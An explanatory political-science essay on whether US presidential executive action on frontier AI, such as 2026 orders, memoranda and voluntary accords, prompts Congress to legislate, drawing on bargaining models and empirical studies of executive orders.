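# Executive action as a means of pushing Congress to legislate on frontier AI

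## What executive action is and how it can move Congress

Only Congress can pass a federal law, but a US president can make a good deal of policy without a new one. Executive action is any step that the president or an agency takes under existing authority, such as an executive order, a memorandum, an agency directive, or a decision about what the government buys. Since 2023, two presidents have used it on frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable models of the day. Congress has passed no statute regulating those models. One hope is that executive action can prompt Congress to pass one, but it is just as easy to imagine Congress taking it as a reason to leave the matter alone.

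### What a president can do alone

Neither the Constitution nor any statute defines an executive order. Richards (2021) explains in *Executive Orders*, a guide for the Congressional Research Service (Congress's in-house research arm), that an order has legal force only if it draws on the president's own constitutional powers or on power that Congress has delegated. Orders that rest on the Constitution alone mostly concern the armed forces and foreign affairs. Orders on domestic policy nearly always get their force from a statute. In April 2020, for instance, Donald Trump used the Defense Production Act, which lets the president allocate scarce materials for national defense, to direct the secretary of agriculture to keep meat and poultry plants running. Many other orders just instruct agencies to study something, set up a committee or change their priorities, which affects private companies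 only indirectly.

An executive order cannot appropriate money. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2, 2026 to set up a voluntary review of new AI models, applies only "subject to the availability of appropriations" (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026). *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) reports that the Treasury had made no specific budget request for the cybersecurity clearinghouse Trump had just told it to form.

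An order also cannot create a crime. Congress defines federal crimes, and some statutes make it a crime to violate orders issued under them. The president can choose which crimes to pursue more aggressively. In the June order, Trump told the attorney general to prioritize enforcing existing laws on identity fraud, computer intrusion and wire fraud when the offender uses AI.

The president also cannot override state law without power from a statute or the Constitution. George W. Bush tried to use a memorandum to make Texas courts give effect to a ruling of the International Court of Justice. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that the memorandum had no legal effect because neither the Constitution nor Congress had given the president that power.

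### Orders, memoranda, directives and agreements

A presidential directive has the same legal effect whether or not the president calls it an executive order, according to a 2000 opinion by the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists in *What’s the Difference Between an Executive Order and a Directive?* (2013). But executive orders of general legal effect must be published in the Federal Register, the government's daily gazette, while a president can leave a memorandum unpublished, and some national security directives stay secret. Three days after the June order, Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, on the use of AI by the defense and intelligence agencies, which the White House announced. A count of executive orders alone would miss actions like this.

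Agency directives come from a department rather than the president. Some bind only other agencies. An agency needs statutory authority to bind a company, and some statutes grant broad authority. Under export control law, for example, the Commerce Department can send a single firm an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public rulemaking. In 2026, without any new law, the administration made Anthropic, one of the leading AI developers, suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities.

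Voluntary agreements are another form of executive action, but they are not legally binding. On September 29, 2026, Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed an accord on safety controls, including independent audits, as The Straits Times reported in *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Trump has called it "morally binding", according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms as an instruction to the companies to police themselves.

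A company that sells to the government, needs export licences and hopes for friendly treatment may not feel free to refuse a voluntary review. Critics call that de facto licensing. The June order expressly rules out any reading that would authorize mandatory licensing, but *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says that a Senate bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalize what the administration already does.

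### What a law requires

A bill becomes law when the House and the Senate pass the same text and the president signs it. A minority of senators can block most bills with a filibuster, which means refusing to let debate end, because ending debate takes 60 of the 100 senators. The president can also reject a bill with a veto, which Congress can override only with two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. Political scientists use the word "pivot" for the legislator whose vote decides whether a bill survives one of these obstacles.

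A statute can do more than executive action. It can appropriate money, create crimes, bind private companies directly and override state law on the same subject, which lawyers call preemption. It is also more durable, because only another statute or a court can undo it, whereas a president can revoke a predecessor's order with a signature.

These rules make it easy for the president to act and hard for Congress to. Because most bills fail, most executive actions will not be followed by a law, however effective they are as pressure. Pressure from the White House helps pass a bill only if it changes the mind of a pivotal member, since members who already favored the bill would have voted for it anyway.

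### Four ways an action can lead to a law

The most direct way for executive action to move Congress is to change the fallback policy, which is the policy that stays in force if Congress passes nothing. Suppose a senator wants no federal testing of AI models and would vote against a bill requiring light testing. The president then makes heavy testing a condition of selling to the government. The senator must now choose between light and heavy testing, so the bill looks better than it did. This works only if the president is willing to sign the lighter version and the heavy policy looks likely to last. An order that a court will probably strike down, or that the next president will revoke, does little to change the senator's choice.

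Codification means that Congress writes into statute a program the president has already set up and run for a while. It moves Congress by giving members an existing program to vote on, with staff and a record they can inspect, rather than by threatening them. In Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican with a bill on government testing of advanced AI, said the administration was doing some testing informally and that he wanted to "firm it up". Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* that a bipartisan House draft in June 2026 would also have codified existing programs.

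Codification can also happen almost unnoticed. Richards describes cases in which the Supreme Court found that Congress had ratified an order merely by funding its results or mentioning it in a later act. One concerned an oil reserve that Warren Harding created in Alaska by order in 1923. Harding may have lacked the authority to include land under water, but the Court held that Congress had cured any defect when it acknowledged the reserve in the act that made Alaska a state.

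Reassertion occurs when the president's action annoys Congress enough that it legislates to limit the power or take it back. This is hard because a president who wants to keep an order will veto its repeal, and one who doesn't can revoke it without Congress. One study that Richards cites suggests that Congress has modified less than 4 percent of executive orders. Congress often repeals an order only when nobody is left to defend it. George H. W. Bush ordered the creation of a fetal tissue bank in 1992, and Congress annulled the order in 1993, after he had left office. In 2005 it revoked an order from 1912.

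Congress has more leverage over executive action when it uses its control of funding, because a president will seldom veto a whole spending or defense bill over one clause. In the first week of his presidency, Barack Obama ordered the Guantánamo Bay detention facility closed. Congress barred the use of funds to bring detainees to the United States, and the facility remained open after Obama's two terms. The Congressional Research Service uses the case to show that an order alone may not be enough. The order did lead to legislation, but the legislation opposed the president's plan. Executive action meant to provoke Congress into regulating AI carries a similar risk. If Congress responds by reasserting its own authority, the resulting law may settle who holds a power over AI companies and leave the companies less regulated than before.

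Finally, executive action can put a subject on Congress's agenda. Orders set deadlines, require reports, and create officials whom committees can call to testify. Five weeks after the June order, the Congressional Research Service was already presenting members with the choice between keeping the voluntary approach and requiring tests before release. This effect is probably the most common and the weakest, since giving a subject attention requires little of Congress. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor.

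One action can work in more than one of these ways. Obama imposed sanctions on Russia through a series of executive orders. In 2017 Congress codified them in statute. It also reasserted its own authority by requiring the president to follow a set procedure before lifting them, because many members did not trust Trump to keep them. Both chambers passed the bill by far more than the two-thirds needed to override a veto, and Trump signed it.

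### Substitution

An executive action can also make a law less likely by doing part of what the law would have done. Members of Congress who cared most about what the action left out may still want a bill, but those who cared only a little can now say that someone is dealing with the problem. Companies can point to the commitments they have made. A president who already has the preferred policy has no reason to spend effort on a statute that would limit the president's own discretion.

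Trump made this argument almost explicitly in September 2026, writing that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president and that the government already has "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over the companies. Roll Call carried the post in the same article as Hawley's remark, and the two Republicans drew opposite conclusions from the same executive powers about whether a law is needed. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, joined dozens of others that week in a letter telling senators that voluntary agreements would keep falling short without binding federal standards, but the accord that followed 13 days later was voluntary.

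It is hard to tell when executive action has substituted for legislation, because the result is that no bill passes. The same thing would happen if Congress was never going to legislate.

### Because of the action, or merely after it

Harry Truman ordered equal treatment in the armed forces in 1948, and Congress passed the Civil Rights Act in 1964. Few people would say the order caused the law, since sixteen years and a mass movement came between them. When a law follows an executive action more quickly, it is more tempting to conclude that the action caused it, but that conclusion is not much safer.

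A single event often moves both branches. The September letter to the Senate cited a summer of incidents involving AI agents, along with accounts from whistleblowers, and events like these would push a president and Congress in the same direction even if the two ignored each other. A White House that sees a bill coming may also act early to shape it or take the credit, in which case the prospect of the bill caused the order. Conversely, presidents tend to turn to orders on subjects where Congress is stuck, so a simple count will make orders look worse at producing laws than they are.

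Some evidence can distinguish these explanations. The simplest is a bill's history before the president acted. Kelley reported the House draft on June 4, 2026, two days after Trump signed the June order. The draft's sponsors must have done most of the work before the signing, so the order cannot explain why the draft exists, though it might have affected what happened to the draft afterward. If a statute adopted the June order's category of "covered frontier model", that would show that the order shaped the law's content, but not that it caused the law to pass. Showing that would require knowing which pivotal members changed position, when, and what reasons they or the lobbyists around them gave at the time.

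A better test is a case where an action ends for reasons unrelated to whether Congress wants a bill, as when a court strikes it down. If the action was pressing Congress by changing what would happen without a law, the pressure should drop once the action is gone, whereas if it was substituting for a law, demand for one should rise. Revocation by a new president is a less clear test, because elections tend to change Congress as well. When Trump revoked Joe Biden's 2023 AI order in January 2025, control of the Senate had changed hands earlier that month. Survey experiments avoid this problem by telling randomly chosen respondents that the president has acted and comparing their support for a law with everyone else's, but they measure respondents' opinions rather than how senators vote.

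### The position in December 2026

The White House's own list, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, shows eleven executive orders on AI between January 2025 and June 2026. Most concern matters such as data centers, exports, schools and procurement. The two most relevant here are the June order on model review and a December 2025 order against state AI laws. Executive action also includes NSPM-11, the September accord and a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, which adopted its charter on October 15 and has 120 days to settle how the government should handle the technology. The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting, Stan reported. It has since set a December 31 deadline for frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors, and six companies have given January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan (2026), in *White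 House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

On December 4, Hashim and colleagues counted three serious frontier AI bills in Congress, each of which would let the government block dangerous models. None has passed. Bills still pending when this Congress ends in early January will lapse, and sponsors will have to reintroduce them in a Congress that Democrats control. Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that the remaining obstacle is a president who prefers light regulation and can veto bills.

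## What bargaining models predict

An executive order puts pressure on Congress only if it looks secure and the president is willing to sign a bill that replaces it. In political scientists' simplest mathematical models of this bargaining, these two conditions conflict, because a president with a secure order has little reason to sign anything else.

### From persuasion to moving first

Richard Neustadt's *Presidential Power* (1960), which shaped the study of the presidency for decades, argued that "presidential power is the power to persuade". Presidents have few formal powers compared with what the public expects of them, so they succeed by convincing legislators, officials and judges that what the White House wants is in their own interest. Neustadt regarded the use of formal powers as a "painful last resort" and doubted that orders would always have much effect. He recorded Harry Truman's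 prediction that Dwight Eisenhower, a former general, would sit in the White House saying "Do this! Do that!" and that nothing would happen (repeated in Mayer, *With the Stroke of a Pen*).

Moe and Howell (1999), in *Unilateral Action and Presidential Power*, replied that presidents often make policy without persuading anyone. A president who wants a new law has to get a bill past committees, both chambers and a possible filibuster. If the president acts alone, Congress has to get a bill through the same stages to undo the action, and the president's allies need to stop it at only one of them. If they fail, the president can still veto the bill, and Congress has overridden only about 7 percent of vetoes. Moe and Howell add that members have little incentive to defend Congress as an institution, because their voters care much more about what an order does to them than about which branch issued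 it.

*Power without Persuasion* (Howell 2003) attributes the president's advantage to moving first and acting alone. Sometimes the threat of an order may be enough to get Congress to legislate. In October 2001, when a bill to federalize airport security looked doomed in the Senate, George W. Bush threatened to federalize it by executive order. Congress passed an airport security law the following month, though the September 11 attacks would have been reason enough to pass one.

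Howell concedes that presidents still need to persuade their own officials, and writes that the armed forces took decades to fully carry out Truman's 1948 order to desegregate. If agencies carry out an order slowly, the fallback policy changes less than the order's text suggests.

### Pivots and the gridlock interval

Predicting when Congress can undo an order requires counting votes. In *Pivotal Politics* (1998), Krehbiel argued that a bill's fate usually depends on the pivots, the members whose votes are needed to end a filibuster or override a veto, rather than on the member who gives it a majority. This explains why gridlock is common even when one party controls Congress and the presidency, and why the bills that pass usually have support from both parties.

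In an invented example, 0 means no federal rules on frontier AI and 100 means the strictest rules anyone proposes. Each player has a favorite point on this scale, and a player's loss from a policy equals the policy's distance from that point. For simplicity, Congress is a single chamber.

- The president is at 20.
- The veto pivot is at 35. Congress needs this member's vote to override a veto of a stricter bill.
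- The lower filibuster pivot is at 40. A stricter bill that the president will sign needs this senator's vote.
- The median member is at 50.
- The upper filibuster pivot is at 60. A bill to loosen the rules needs this senator's vote.

Current policy is at 45. The median member wants to raise it to 50, but the president would veto the bill and the member at 35 would help sustain the veto. The president wants to lower it, but the senator at 60 would filibuster. Any change to a policy between 35 and 60 would be blocked in one of these two ways, so that range is the gridlock interval.

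A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare uses family leave as its example. Existing policy lay between the median member and the veto pivot on the president's side, so the president would veto any bill that moved it toward the median, and Congress could not override him. George H. W. Bush vetoed family leave bills in 1990 and 1992, and Bill Clinton signed one within weeks of taking office in 1993. Congress had also changed, but the most important change was that the president no longer wanted to block the bill.

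### Why the president stops at 35

If the president acts alone, an order at 20, the president's favorite point, would backfire. The veto pivot at 35 is equally far from 20 and 50, and so would prefer a bill just below 50 to the order. Congress could pass that bill and override the veto, leaving the president with a stricter policy than the original 45. An order at 30 would also fail, because Congress could replace it with a veto-proof bill just below 40.

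An order at 35 is safe from override because the veto pivot prefers that point to any bill. The president gets 10 of the 25 points of loosening that an unconstrained president would take. Moe and Howell derive the same limit in general form, but they warn that such models overstate Congress's ability to respond. If members cannot organize an override in practice, the president can go below 35.

Courts can set a tighter limit. In *The Cost of Unilateral Action*, Foster (2016) assumes that judges overturn any order that moves policy more than a certain distance. If that distance were 6 points, the president would stop at 39. Moe and Howell expected the limit to be loose most of the time, because presidents appoint the judges and courts depend on the executive to enforce their rulings. They still thought the Supreme Court was a bigger threat to a president than Congress, because nine justices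 can act together more easily than hundreds of legislators.

Parties may matter as well. Chiou and Rothenberg (2014), in *The Elusive Search for Presidential Power*, compared three models with the record of significant executive orders from 1947 to 2002. In the first, the president needs nobody's acquiescence. In the second, the president responds to the chamber's median member, and in the third, to the median member of the majority party. The majority-party model fitted best, which means that the president's own party is the constraint when it holds the chamber.

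In the numerical example, suppose the president's party has the majority and its median member is at 42. Current policy, at 45, is 3 points too strict for that member. An order at 39 would be 3 points too loose and therefore just tolerable, but an order at 35 would not be. If the other party had the majority and its median member was at 58, any loosening would make that member worse off.

A party can enforce such a limit without passing a law. Chiou and Rothenberg (2014), summarizing their research for a London School of Economics blog, cite riders on spending bills and obstruction of appointments as ways to do this. Foster quotes two of their cases. In May 1997 Clinton agreed not to issue an order favorable to organized labor because Senate Republicans were holding up the nominee for labor secretary. In 1985 Ronald Reagan dropped a planned order relaxing affirmative action after legislators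 objected, although Congress probably could not have overridden the order.

The cases make the mechanism plausible, but the statistical test covers only executive orders. In the Niskanen Center's *Do presidents have the power to act alone*, the political scientist Jon Rogowski said that memoranda and other less visible documents make up a growing share of important presidential directives. A president who issues fewer executive orders under a hostile majority may be using these other documents instead.

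### A secure order leaves no room for a law

Suppose the president has ordered 35 and everyone expects the order to last forever. The president will sign only bills below 35, since the president prefers the order to anything stricter. No bill passes, because the senator at 60 will accept only bills above 35.

The order has hurt the senator at 60, whose loss rose from 15 points to 25. That senator would now vote for a bill at 45, which would restore the old policy. But pressure on the senator does not help when the president prefers the order to every bill the senator would accept. At most, Congress could write the order into statute at exactly 35, which would benefit neither side.

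The president might not be able to get around this by ordering something that both sides dislike. An order at 90 would make almost everyone want a law, but the president would want to escape it more than anyone in Congress would, and could revoke it with a signature. Members who understood this could wait for the president to revoke the order instead of passing a law.

### When a successor might replace the order

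The result changes if the order may not last. Suppose there is an even chance that a successor replaces it with an order at 80, and that both sides care only about policy after the succession. The president loses 15 points if the present order survives and 60 if it is replaced, an average of 37.5, so he or she will sign any bill below 57.5. The senator at 60 loses 25 points under the present order and 20 under the successor's, an average of 22.5, and will accept any bill above 37.5. Both therefore prefer any bill between 37.5 and 57.5 to no bill.

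The median member would propose a law at 50. The president gains 7.5 points from that law, the senator at 60 gains 12.5, and the median member 22.5. A successor at 80 could not repeal the law by executive order. The senator at 40 would filibuster any stricter bill.

Both the chance of replacement and what the successor would do matter. The first and third rows below differ only in the chance of replacement.

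| What may happen to the order at 35 | President signs bills below | Senator at 60 accepts bills above | Room for a law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing: it is permanent | 35 | 35 | None |
| 10% chance that a successor orders 80 | 39.5 | 35.5 | 4 points |
| Even chance that a successor orders 80 | 57.5 | 37.5 | 20 points |
| Even chance that a successor orders 65 | 50 | 45 | 5 points |
| Even chance that a court restores 45 | 40 | 40 | None |

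The table includes a row for 65 because 80 may be unrealistic. A successor facing the same Congress would also have to worry about an override and might stop at a veto pivot on the strict side, which would leave a quarter of the room.

The last row shows that uncertainty alone does not give both sides a reason to legislate. If a court might restore 45, the president has something to lose, but the senator at 60 has exactly as much to gain by waiting. A law at 40 would leave both no better or worse off. But a successor's order at 80 would overshoot the senator too, which gives both sides a reason to prefer a fixed law in the middle.

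Fear of the next president's order made a law possible here, and the current president's own order contributed less than it seems to. If the president had left policy at 45, with the same risk that a successor would move it to 80, the two sides could still have agreed on anything between 42.5 and 62.5. The order setting policy at 35 moved that range 5 points in the president's favor.

Foster (2020), in *Anticipating unilateralism*, works out a more general version. Congress moves first, knowing that the president will issue an order if it passes nothing. Then comes an election, after which a new president can reverse an order but not a law. Let *p* be the president's favorite point, *m* the point favored by both the median member and the challenger, *θ* the chance that the challenger wins, and *δ* the weight that everyone puts on the second term relative to the first. When the legislator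 who can block a bill is close enough to the president, the compromise is

*p* + *θ*(*m* − *p*) × *δ*/(1 + *δ*).

If the president is at 20, the median and challenger are at 60, the chance of turnover is even, and both terms get nearly equal weight, the formula puts the compromise at about 30. As the chance of turnover rises, the compromise moves toward Congress. With no chance of turnover, the formula gives 20, so the president will sign only a law that copies the order.

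Foster uses the model to argue that a member of Congress near the middle can do better under a law than under an executive order, even if that member dislikes the president's policy. An order exposes the member to an extreme policy now and perhaps to the opposite extreme later, whereas a law can hold policy at a moderate point. The president and the median member are indifferent between a suitable compromise and an order, and a centrist who could block the bill strictly prefers the compromise. Foster therefore rejects the explanation that Congress doesn't act because centrists who dislike the president's policy prefer an order that a later president can undo.

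Congress usually does not legislate when it expects an executive order, although bargaining models predict that it would. Congress passed an equivalent law before the president acted in only one of Foster's opening cases, when Franklin Roosevelt threatened to act on farm prices in 1942. The outcome in 2011 was more typical. Barack Obama began a series of executive actions that year, partly to press Congress to pass a stalled jobs bill, but the bill still did not advance.

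### What only a statute can provide

A president with a secure order may still want something that no order can deliver, most clearly money. Moe and Howell call the power to appropriate it Congress's "trump card". If Congress does nothing, an order succeeds unless it needs funding. John F. Kennedy created the Peace Corps by order in 1961, after three years of failed attempts in Congress, and at first paid for it from discretionary funds. Congress passed the Peace Corps Act that September.

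Moe and Howell think presidents can often soften this constraint by slipping a request into a large spending bill, or by starting small with existing funds and asking for more once a program has supporters. A president can also avoid it by choosing actions that cost little, such as changing how agencies interpret a rule.

To add preemption to the numerical example, suppose the order at 35 is permanent again, but the president also wants to override state AI laws and cannot do so alone. The president and the senator at 40 would each accept a bill 10 points stricter than they otherwise would if it included preemption. The senator at 60 dislikes preemption and would need a bill 5 points stricter in return, and the median member doesn't care. The president will now sign a bill with preemption as strict as 45, and the senator at 60 will accept one as lax as 40, so any bill with preemption between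 40 and 45 can pass.

The bargain exists because the president gains more from preemption than the senator at 60 loses. If the senator lost more than the president gained, there would be no deal, however much the senator disliked the order. When an order is secure, it gives the president leverage only if a bill contains something that the president cannot get alone and would gain more from than the senator would lose by agreeing to it. Durability meets this condition when the president fears that a successor will revoke the order. Appropriations, preemption and a new rule on who is liable for harm caused by AI might also meet it.

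Even then, the order mainly changes the terms of the deal. Without it, policy would have stayed at 45, and the same trade would have allowed a law between 50 and 55. The order moved the deal 10 points toward the president, but a deal was possible without it. If Congress passed such a law, its text would reflect the order, and an observer could easily conclude that the order had caused Congress to act.

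Foster's 2016 paper models the general case of a trade across two issues, one that the president controls by order and one that requires Congress. Some deal makes both sides better off unless current policy already lies exactly on the line between their favorite policy combinations. This conclusion is much more optimistic than Krehbiel's, and it depends on allowing the two sides to trade across issues.

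A deal also depends on trust. In Foster's model, the president can accept the deal and then use an order to reverse the concession on the issue the president controls. Congress can refuse to cooperate and please its own supporters instead. If the two deal with each other repeatedly and care enough about the future, both can keep the bargain because breaking it would end cooperation. Otherwise, Congress needs a bill that prevents the president from reversing the concession. A law that grants preemption immediately but lets agencies decide how strict federal rules are would give the president what the president wanted while leaving the concession easy to reverse.

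For frontier AI, this suggests considering what the president needs from Congress as well as how much an order alarms its members. A president who favors light rules can keep them light without a statute, but still needs Congress for new funding and for most preemption of state law. If the president wants either badly enough, members who want stricter testing can ask for it in exchange for their votes.

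### Mistakes, blame and credit

These calculations assume that everyone knows everyone else's favorite point and the chance that the order will survive. In reality, a president can misjudge how far Congress will go. A president who thought the veto pivot was at 20 instead of 35 would issue the order at 20 and provoke a law near 50. Reassertion never occurs in the full-information version because the president always foresees it and chooses an order that won't provoke it. When Congress does reassert itself, miscalculation is one likely reason.

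Uncertainty about the president's expectations can also prevent a good bargain. Suppose members do not know whether the president sees a 10 percent or a 50 percent chance of a successor at 80. The president would sign a bill at 39 in either case, but would sign a bill at 50 only if the chance seemed to be 50 percent. Members must therefore choose between a weak law and the risk of a veto. The president has good reason to sound confident that the order will last, because that frightens members, but it also leads them to expect a veto.

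Electoral motives change the result even when everyone understands the policy. In Foster's 2016 model, Congress benefits directly from refusing the president. In the example with an even chance of a successor at 80, the lowest bill that the senator at 60 will accept rises by one point for each point of that benefit. If the benefit exceeds 20 points, no bargain is possible.

The 2020 model explains where such a benefit might come from. A group of voters, donors or activists can affect a legislator's chance of re-election but does not know whether the legislator is a centrist or a hard-liner. Centrists gain more from a compromise, so voting for one makes a legislator look like a centrist. Voting for it also keeps the legislator relevant to future policy, which gives the group a reason to intervene in the election. Rejecting the bill removes that reason by leaving policy to the president. If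 the group is powerful enough and the legislator values the seat, even a centrist who likes the law will vote against it.

This theory answers Foster's puzzle about why Congress so often lets the president act, but it is hard to test because a senator who rejects a bill from conviction casts the same vote as one who rejects it from fear of donors. It does predict that pressure from an executive order will work best on members whose supporters are moderate or inattentive, and worst on those who expect a strong challenge from their own side.

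Some bills are not meant to become law. Foster cites Groseclose and McCarty (2001) on how Congress may send the president a bill to draw a veto and make the president look extreme. An order that gives members a popular target could lead to more such bills without making a statute more likely.

Presidents have electoral motives too. In research that Grossmann discusses in *Will Trump have unilateral power or just pretend he does*, Kenneth Lowande finds that presidents often use unilateral action to claim credit while changing little policy. Such an order barely changes the fallback policy, so in the models it gives the president almost no power over Congress, however much press coverage it receives. It may also hurt the president's public standing, since Reeves and Rogowski found in survey experiments that people tend to react badly when a president acts alone.

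Foster describes an argument by Howell and Wolton (2018) that presidents may take on more authority because it is easy to reverse, which gives their own voters a reason to turn out. A president facing an even chance of a successor at 80 could therefore recognize that a law at 50 would be safer and still prefer to campaign on protecting the order.

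## What statistical studies and survey experiments have found

Political scientists have counted executive orders for decades, mostly to find out what makes presidents sign them, and one possible cause they examine is the makeup of Congress. None of the best-known studies takes legislation as the outcome, so they don't show whether orders lead to laws. The counts do test the bargaining models' assumption that presidents hold back when Congress could retaliate.

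### Orders under a hostile Congress

Deering and Maltzman (1999), in *The Politics of Executive Orders*, argued that a hostile Congress gives presidents a reason to sign executive orders, because it won't pass their bills, but also a reason for caution, because it may overturn what they do. They tested this on the number of orders signed each year after the Second World War. According to *Revisiting the Two Presidencies*, they found that presidents signed significantly more orders the further their views were from those of the median members of the House and Senate. Presidents also signed more when the positions of the veto pivots made an override less likely.

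In *Power without Persuasion*, Howell found that presidents issued fewer significant orders under divided government, which suggests that their caution about being reversed outweighs their frustration with Congress. Several other researchers found no consistent effect of divided government. These findings can be reconciled if a hostile Congress makes a president both keener to act alone and more afraid of a reversal, since the two effects could roughly cancel out.

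Bolton and Thrower (2015) argue in *Legislative Capacity and Executive Unilateralism* that how freely presidents can issue orders Congress opposes depends on the period, because Congress used to be much worse at checking them. Its committees had just over 300 staff in total in 1914, compared with over 3,000 a century later. Until 1946, it typically borrowed experts from the agencies it was supposed to oversee. With more staff, Congress can write tighter laws when it distrusts the president, rather than vague ones that leave plenty of room for orders.

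To test this, Bolton and Thrower counted every non-ceremonial order from 1905 to 2013 and split the series at 1945. They compared each president's years under divided and unified government, adjusting for war, inflation, federal spending and the first and last years of a presidency. Presidents signed 55 percent more orders a year under divided government before 1945, but 10 percent fewer from 1945 on. Bolton and Thrower then replaced the split with congressional spending and committee staff, and again found that the effect of divided government depended on Congress's resources.

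The 55 percent figure rests on only about six years of divided government out of those 40, the last two years of William Howard Taft's, Woodrow Wilson's and Herbert Hoover's presidencies. This makes the effect of a hostile Congress hard to separate from the effect of a presidency nearing its end. The later period has much more divided government, but the effect is small. George W. Bush and Barack Obama each averaged about 35 orders a year, so 10 percent is three or four orders. When Bolton and Thrower moved the split between the two periods to 1946 or 1947, the result narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance.

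In their later book *Checks in the Balance*, Bolton and Thrower extend the argument to state legislatures and governors. They argue that a legislature needs both resources and formal powers to restrain an executive. On a subject as technical as frontier AI, the number of expert committee staff would therefore matter as well as the number of votes.

Donald Trump's second term is an extreme case of the postwar pattern. *Executive (Dis)Order* (2026), an analysis critical of the orders by the advocacy group States United, counts 292 between January 20, 2025 and October 22, 2026, while Republicans controlled both chambers. That is about 167 a year, the highest rate since Franklin Roosevelt. Harry Truman, Dwight Eisenhower, Bill Clinton, Obama and Joe Biden also signed orders faster under unified government, but Trump's pace rose in his first term after Republicans lost the House.

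These raw rates don't account for timing. Recent presidents have mostly had unified government in their first two years, when they are also busy reversing their predecessors' policies. Trump signed 143 of the 292 orders in his first 100 days. Congress enacted five laws in the same period, so little legislation accompanied the orders even with a friendly majority.

### Orders that help Congress

In *The Dual Executive*, Belco and Rottinghaus (2017) argue that presidents sign many orders as administrators, to carry out laws or help Congress pass them, rather than to get around Congress. Belco and Rottinghaus collected more than 5,000 executive orders and proclamations, another kind of published presidential directive, from 1933 to 2009.

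They illustrate the difference with Obama in their introduction. In January 2014 he asked Congress to raise the national minimum wage from $7.25 an hour to $10.10, then ordered the higher wage for workers on new federal service contracts. House Speaker John Boehner warned that Obama would "run into a brick wall" if he ignored the Constitution. Congress left the national minimum at $7.25 for the rest of Obama's presidency.

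In 2010, by contrast, the promise of an executive order helped Obama pass his health care bill. A group of anti-abortion Democrats led by Representative Bart Stupak wanted the bill to bar federal funding for abortions. The House version did this, but the Senate version did not. Obama promised to put the restriction in an executive order instead, which persuaded the group to support the bill. He signed the law on March 23 and the order the next day.

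This is the clearest example in these studies of executive action helping a bill through, and it worked as a concession rather than a threat. Stupak's group wanted the order and accepted it in place of language they could not get into the bill. A statistician looking for laws that followed orders would miss this case, because the order came after the law.

Belco and Rottinghaus also describe a case in the more familiar sequence, where the order came before the law. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, Obama issued an order creating a task force of state and federal officials to restore the Gulf Coast. In 2012 Congress passed a law that gave the work to an independent council. Obama objected to the change and to how Congress planned to pay for the recovery, but he revoked his order and issued another to carry out the law. The task force may have given Congress something to build on, but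 the spill would have been reason enough to legislate, and the law took control away from the body Obama had chosen.

Laws can also come so long after an executive action that it makes little sense to credit the president for them. Truman issued two proclamations in 1945, one asserting control over the continental shelf and the other establishing fishery zones. Bailey and Rottinghaus write in *Reexamining the Use of Unilateral Orders* that Congress passed similar legislation in 1953 and 1976.

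Their own study uses a database of more than 5,000 orders and proclamations to examine what authority presidents cite. Presidents tend to cite a statute when Congress is strong, meaning its majority party is large and united, and to rely on their own constitutional powers when Congress is weak. Counting both kinds of order together hides this pattern, because a strong Congress might leave the total unchanged while pushing the president toward actions it has already authorized.

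### What a count leaves out

A simple count of executive orders gives Trump's 2025 order about water pressure in showers the same weight as the order to desegregate the army. Bolton and Thrower exclude only ceremonial orders, such as those creating flags and seals, whereas Howell tried to identify the important ones. Chiou and Rothenberg used a statistical model to estimate each order's significance. Kaufman and Rogowski, in *Presidential policymaking, 1877–2020*, used machine learning to rate more than 50,000 directives of all kinds. The numbered series of executive orders had reached only 14,409 by June 2026, so most of these directives would not appear in a study of executive orders.

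The choice matters for the finding that presidents are more cautious under divided government. Some of the postwar drop may just be a switch to the memoranda and other documents that Rogowski described to the Niskanen Center. Researchers who judge importance by press coverage face a different problem. Fights with Congress attract coverage, so an order could be classed as "significant" partly because Congress reacted to it.

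Timing also makes it hard to tell whether orders help bills pass. Bolton and Thrower cite three earlier studies in which presidents signed more orders when they had more success in Congress. This may be because new laws are often carried out by order, and a president with a cooperative Congress has more new laws to carry out. The orders on abortion funding and the Gulf Coast would both strengthen the correlation, although each came after the law it accompanied.

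The most effective threats may be missing from the data, because if Congress passes a bill to avoid a threatened order, the president never issues the order. Orders that a president drops because Congress would overturn them are also missing, and they lead to no law. *Policymaking by the Executive*, a study of what became of presidents' proposals, notes that researchers have done little systematic work on why presidents fail to act alone after Congress does nothing, probably because non-events are hard to study. Howell's airport security case is valuable because somebody recorded the threat. Nobody knows how many other threats went unrecorded, or how many Congress ignored.

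### From signature to policy

Much of the bargaining over an order happens before the president signs it. In *By Executive Order* (2021), Andrew Rudalevige describes how the president's Office of Management and Budget circulates drafts to the agencies they would affect. A review for the Cato Institute explains that the agencies push back and some drafts never reach the president. A president who threatens Congress with an order may therefore have to persuade the executive branch first.

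Lowande argues in *False Front* (2024) that presidents habitually claim credit for orders that change little because the public expects them to solve problems beyond their power. He told Grossmann that announcing a solution anyway wins presidents the support of organized groups but may reduce public trust in them later. An order that changes little gives a bill's opponents no reason to bargain, and it may satisfy the people who were asking for the law.

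It is hard to measure how often agencies carry out executive orders, because much of their work cannot be seen from outside. Kennedy and Rudalevige (2025), in *Implementing executive orders in the administrative state*, check whether an agency published a final rule in response to an order. This measure is clear, but it would not count an order that works through contracts or voluntary agreements.

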